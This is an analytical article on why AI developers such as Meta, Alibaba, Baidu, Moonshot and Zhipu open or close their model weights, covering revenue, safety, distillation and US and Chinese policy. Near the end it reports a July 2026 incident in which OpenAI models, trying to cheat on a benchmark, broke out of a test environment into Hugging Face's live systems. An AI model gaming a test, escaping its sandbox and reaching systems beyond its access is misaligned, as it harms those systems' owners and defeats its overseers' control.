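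Baidu, China's largest search company, released the weights of one flagship model but not those of its successor. Its chief executive, Robin Li, argued in 2024 that closed models would stay ahead. In February 2025, a few weeks after DeepSeek released R1, Baidu announced that it would open its next flagship, ERNIE 4.5, and it published the weights that June under the Apache 2.0 license. Li told investors that DeepSeek had shown how openness speeds adoption. But Baidu launched the following flagship, ERNIE 5.0, only as a service in November 2025.

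The change at Moonshot and Zhipu has lasted longer. Both kept earlier flagship models closed but have openly released a series of flagships since the summer of 2025.

| Developer | Earlier policy | Change | Later flagship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Published Llama flagships | Closed Muse Spark, April 2026 | Muse Wonder, October 2026: closed |
| Alibaba | Published most Qwen models | Closed Qwen3-Max, September 2025 | Qwen3.8-Max, 2026: open weights, restricted license |
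| Baidu | Closed | Opened ERNIE 4.5, June 2025 | ERNIE 5.0, November 2025: closed at launch |
| Moonshot | Closed first model | Opened K2, July 2025 | K3.1 Pro, November 2026: open weights |
| Zhipu | Closed GLM-4, opened smaller models | Opened GLM-4.5, July 2025 | GLM 5.3, August 2026: open weights |

A company's label as "open" or "closed" is evidently a poor guide to whether it will release its next model openly, because two of these five developers have reversed their policies on open release at least twice in two years.

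### Had they caught up?

Rivals can learn more from a developer's models when it is near the frontier, so a developer may stop releasing its best models because it has caught up. Muse Wonder fits this explanation well, since Lambert ranks it behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on standard tests and level with the best models from OpenAI and Google.

Closeness to the frontier cannot fully explain why Meta kept Muse Spark closed, because companies in similar positions have made the opposite choice. Muse Spark was 2.6 points behind the frontier on Epoch AI's index and more than 5 points ahead of the best open model, and Habibi found that a large lead over the free alternatives makes release less likely. But Meta openly released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, when it was only 71 days behind the closed frontier and was the strongest open model. Moonshot also openly released K3.1 Pro when it was 64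 days behind.

Meta may have had more to hide in 2026. In a technical post, it told Kahn's readers that it had rebuilt its methods and could match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. But six months later it published the weights of Spark 1.2, which also revealed the network's design, so it either did not consider the design very valuable or thought a six-month head start was enough.

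Baidu's record only partly supports the idea that developers release their models openly when they are behind and stop once they catch up. It opened ERNIE 4.5 after DeepSeek had overtaken it, which fits, but it had not clearly reached the frontier when it launched ERNIE 5.0 as a closed model.

### Did they need the income?

Meta expects to spend $135 billion to $145 billion on data centers and other long-lived assets in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025 (Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). Its free cash flow, the money left after such spending, fell from $10.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $2.1 billion a year later. Investors want to know how Meta will earn back what it spends, and *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models to challenge Anthropic and OpenAI* (AsiaOne, 2026) mentions subscriptions to Meta's Muse assistant as one possibility.

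Subscriptions would have to grow a great deal to cover Meta's capital spending. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had Muse accounts by October. If all of them paid a hypothetical $20 a month, Meta would collect $2.4 billion a year, less than 2% of its capital spending. Most of the return will presumably have to come from advertising and keeping people in Meta's apps. A better assistant helps with that only if competitors don't have the same one, which gives Meta a reason to withhold the weights even from companies that would never have paid for them.

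The timing also suggests a commercial motive. In 2024 Zuckerberg wrote that selling access was not Meta's business. By July 2026 Meta was selling access to Muse Spark 1.1, which still trailed OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models on at least one programming test (Fortune, 2026). A company that expects to start selling access in a few months has good reason to keep its model closed until then, because it can't undo a release. This would explain why Meta kept Muse Spark closed before it had any sales to protect, though Meta has not given this as its reason.

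The evidence for Alibaba is more direct, but it comes from the insider who complained that open source did not help the cloud business, not from an official statement.

Moonshot and DeepSeek don't fit this explanation well, because they need income far more urgently than Meta does and still publish their best models. Moonshot chose to charge hosts instead, and Alibaba has adopted similar terms for Qwen3.8-Max. Financial pressure therefore seems to push developers toward stricter terms, but whether they close the model or write a tougher license probably depends on their other resources. Meta has plenty of computers and billions of users, so unlike Moonshot, it can reach customers without help from hosts.

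#### Selling first and releasing later

A developer can also keep a model closed while it is new and publish its weights once sales start to fall. RedMonk finds that Chinese developers usually publish weights 10 to 14 days after announcing a model, while American developers often take 100 days or more. Meta's delays grew from zero days for some early Llama models to 96 days for Llama 3.1.

The delay matters a lot because models become outdated so quickly. Suppose a model's market is not growing and its revenue halves every 12 weeks, in line with the decline in market share that Zhang and colleagues measured.

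- Share of lifetime revenue earned before release = 1 − 0.5^(days of delay ÷ 84).

A developer that waits 12 days to release the weights earns about 9% of the total income before any other host can offer the model. If it waits 100 days, it earns 56%. Both figures are somewhat too high, since real models need a few weeks to gain customers, but they show why delay appeals to a developer that wants both income and the attention that comes with release. Users eventually get the weights, but only after the model has become less valuable to everybody.

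### Did rivals gain more than they did?

Llama helped many of Meta's competitors. DeepSeek, for example, used Llama and Qwen models when it trained smaller models on R1's outputs. Alibaba's Qwen models have also helped DeepSeek and ByteDance. Meta and Alibaba could each naturally conclude that they were paying for other companies' research.

There is little sign that fear of copying changed their minds. The Alibaba insider complained about something else. Zuckerberg has made a point of defending distillation, the method by which rivals would learn most from a Muse model. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes him as saying that "you can learn from anything you can observe". He is unlikely to have said this if copying were his main fear, although a company that is mostly behind has more to gain from distillation than to lose.

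RedMonk attributes some of American developers' reluctance to publish weights to fear of distillation. Closing a model only partly protects against distillation, since Anthropic's accusation in February 2026 concerned a model that had never been open. This fear may still explain both companies' decisions, but nobody has published the figures needed to test that.

### Were safety and politics the reason?

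Meta's stated reason for withholding models is safety. Zuckerberg raised it in July 2025, and Muse Spark was described at its launch as "not suitable for open sourcing", according to RedMonk. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the company gave the open version extra safety training. Lambert estimates that this training lowered the model's score on the Artificial Analysis index by about one point. Zuckerberg also promised that an independent board would approve the safety criteria for releases.

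These measures are real and make it plausible that safety delayed the release, but they explain the overall pattern less well. Spark 1.2 was a later version of the model that Meta had considered unsuitable in April, and extra training made it acceptable by October. If only training was missing, Meta could have done it sooner. Meta also didn't cite safety as the reason for keeping Muse Wonder's weights private when it announced the model.

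Meta probably moved back toward openness for political reasons. In its August essay, it presented American open models as the answer to DeepSeek and Moonshot, and asked Washington to ease restrictions on training data. Nolan suggests that open release gives Meta an argument for government support and may help it regain momentum after several disappointing models. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, agreed with Zuckerberg that open AI is valuable but objected that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's systems.

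The stated or likely reason Baidu, Zhipu and Moonshot opened their models was to get attention, and safety and spending had little to do with it. The need for income explains more of the closings than anything else, though closeness to the frontier is a reasonable second explanation for Muse Wonder. For Meta, that conclusion is an inference from timing and accounts, and it goes further than what the company has admitted.

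### What Washington could do

A government may stop a developer that wants to keep releasing its models. Less than a week after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, the Treasury Secretary and the White House science adviser floated sanctions, a ban on American companies' use of Chinese models, and other penalties. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said his agency regarded Chinese distillation as intellectual property theft, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*.

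A ban would cut off Moonshot's income, as blacklisting the company would, but it wouldn't remove K3 from anyone's computers. The companies most likely to obey are the ones that pay, while hobbyists and foreign users would keep using it for free.

Safety rules could have a similar effect without mentioning openness. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary review of advanced models' national security risks before release, according to Citizen Digital's *Meta releases new AI model as Zuckerberg lays out vision*. If such a review became compulsory, it would burden open models most, because the developer of a closed model can fix a fault after release if reviewers missed it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to hold Chinese models to the same standards as American ones, but there were no detailed American standards at the time.

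### What Beijing could do

China's government can stop its companies from publishing weights at any time. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, infers from this that officials considered the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 an acceptable risk. China benefits considerably from open models, which put Chinese technology into companies around the world, help start-ups attract investors, and undercut expensive American services.

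In a speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping called for China to encourage "open source and openness". His next point was the need for security and control. Many observers took the speech as an endorsement of open release, but Webster thinks they read too much into one line. Chinese policy has long insisted on both development and security, without settling which takes priority when they conflict.

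Webster thinks fear of dissent is unlikely to trigger a crackdown. The strongest models need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity, and anyone who used one to organize against the Party would still have to reach people over networks that the state monitors closely. Cyberattacks on Chinese targets are a more plausible trigger. In July, before K3 came out, the researcher Mark Witzke told Shen (2026) that China might decide models were too dangerous to release, especially openly, once they approached the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos.

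The British and American tests found that K3 was still far behind the best models at the most serious attacks. But the risk of a ban rises as that gap closes, so a Chinese developer could lose permission to publish its models just when they became good enough to compete with the leaders'.

### The letter and its critics

American technology companies reacted quickly to the threat of a ban. Dozens of companies signed Nvidia's open letter when it appeared on 24 July, and by RedMonk's count the number soon reached 235. Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend, but Anthropic did not.

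The signers concede that nobody can recall published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. They argue that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of similar ability that they can inspect and run themselves. They add that a few closed models would be single points of failure, which can be breached or go wrong in ways that outsiders can't detect. Nvidia and the other signers want the law to target unlawful extraction from closed models without restricting distillation in general.

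Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact. He argues that a developer that has released its weights can no longer cut off a dangerous user or fix a safeguard, and that this matters more as models become more capable. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether defenders or attackers gain more when everyone has the same model.

Both sides can cite an incident from July 2026. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reports that OpenAI models broke out of a test environment while trying to cheat on a benchmark, and got into Hugging Face's live systems. When Hugging Face asked commercial closed models to analyze the attack, their safeguards blocked the request, so it used an open model instead. To the signers, the incident shows a closed developer losing control and an open model helping the victim. But it also shows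 what a strong model can do to a well-run company, and publishing such a model's weights would give anyone that ability. One incident isn't enough to tell whether open release helps defenders more than it helps attackers.

Most of the positions match the companies' commercial interests. Chipmakers and hosts such as Together AI and Fireworks sell more when there are more open models. Coinbase, another signer, had cut its AI bill nearly in half by using Chinese open models. OpenAI and Google could sign without risking much, since each already gives away weaker models and keeps its best closed. Anthropic sells only closed models and was preparing to list its shares, so cheap competition threatened it at a bad moment. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, warned of regulatory capture, in which established companies use safety rules to keep competitors out.

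Meta's position is harder to predict from its interests. Zuckerberg opposed restricting Chinese models, even though a ban would have left Muse Spark Open with few strong open rivals in the United States. He may have thought that a law against Chinese weights could easily lead to a law against open weights in general.

### Building on the next release

*Life After Llama* reported that developers who had built on Llama were worried when Meta kept Muse Spark closed. Their existing models continued to work, because Meta could not withdraw them, but they did not get the next version. They waited 18 months after Llama 4 for Meta's next large open model, Muse Spark Open. It had a new license and design, so they had to test their products again much as if they had changed suppliers.

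Outsiders who plan around a future release are relying on a decision that the developer hasn't made and has no duty to make. Meta's promise to publish Spark 1.2 was more useful than the hope it expressed in April of opening later versions, because the promise named a model, but neither statement included a date. A company that depends on open weights can protect itself by keeping its own test cases and training data in a form that works with any model, checking the license of every version, and considering how the developer earns money. Nvidia is likely to keep publishing as long as free models help it sell chips, whereas a start-up may close its models or make its terms more demanding once it has customers it doesn't want to lose.

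Using models from several developers also reduces the risk. A business that could switch among Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek would be little affected if one of them stopped being released openly. But all three are Chinese, so a decision by the Chinese or US government could cut off the next versions of all of them at once.
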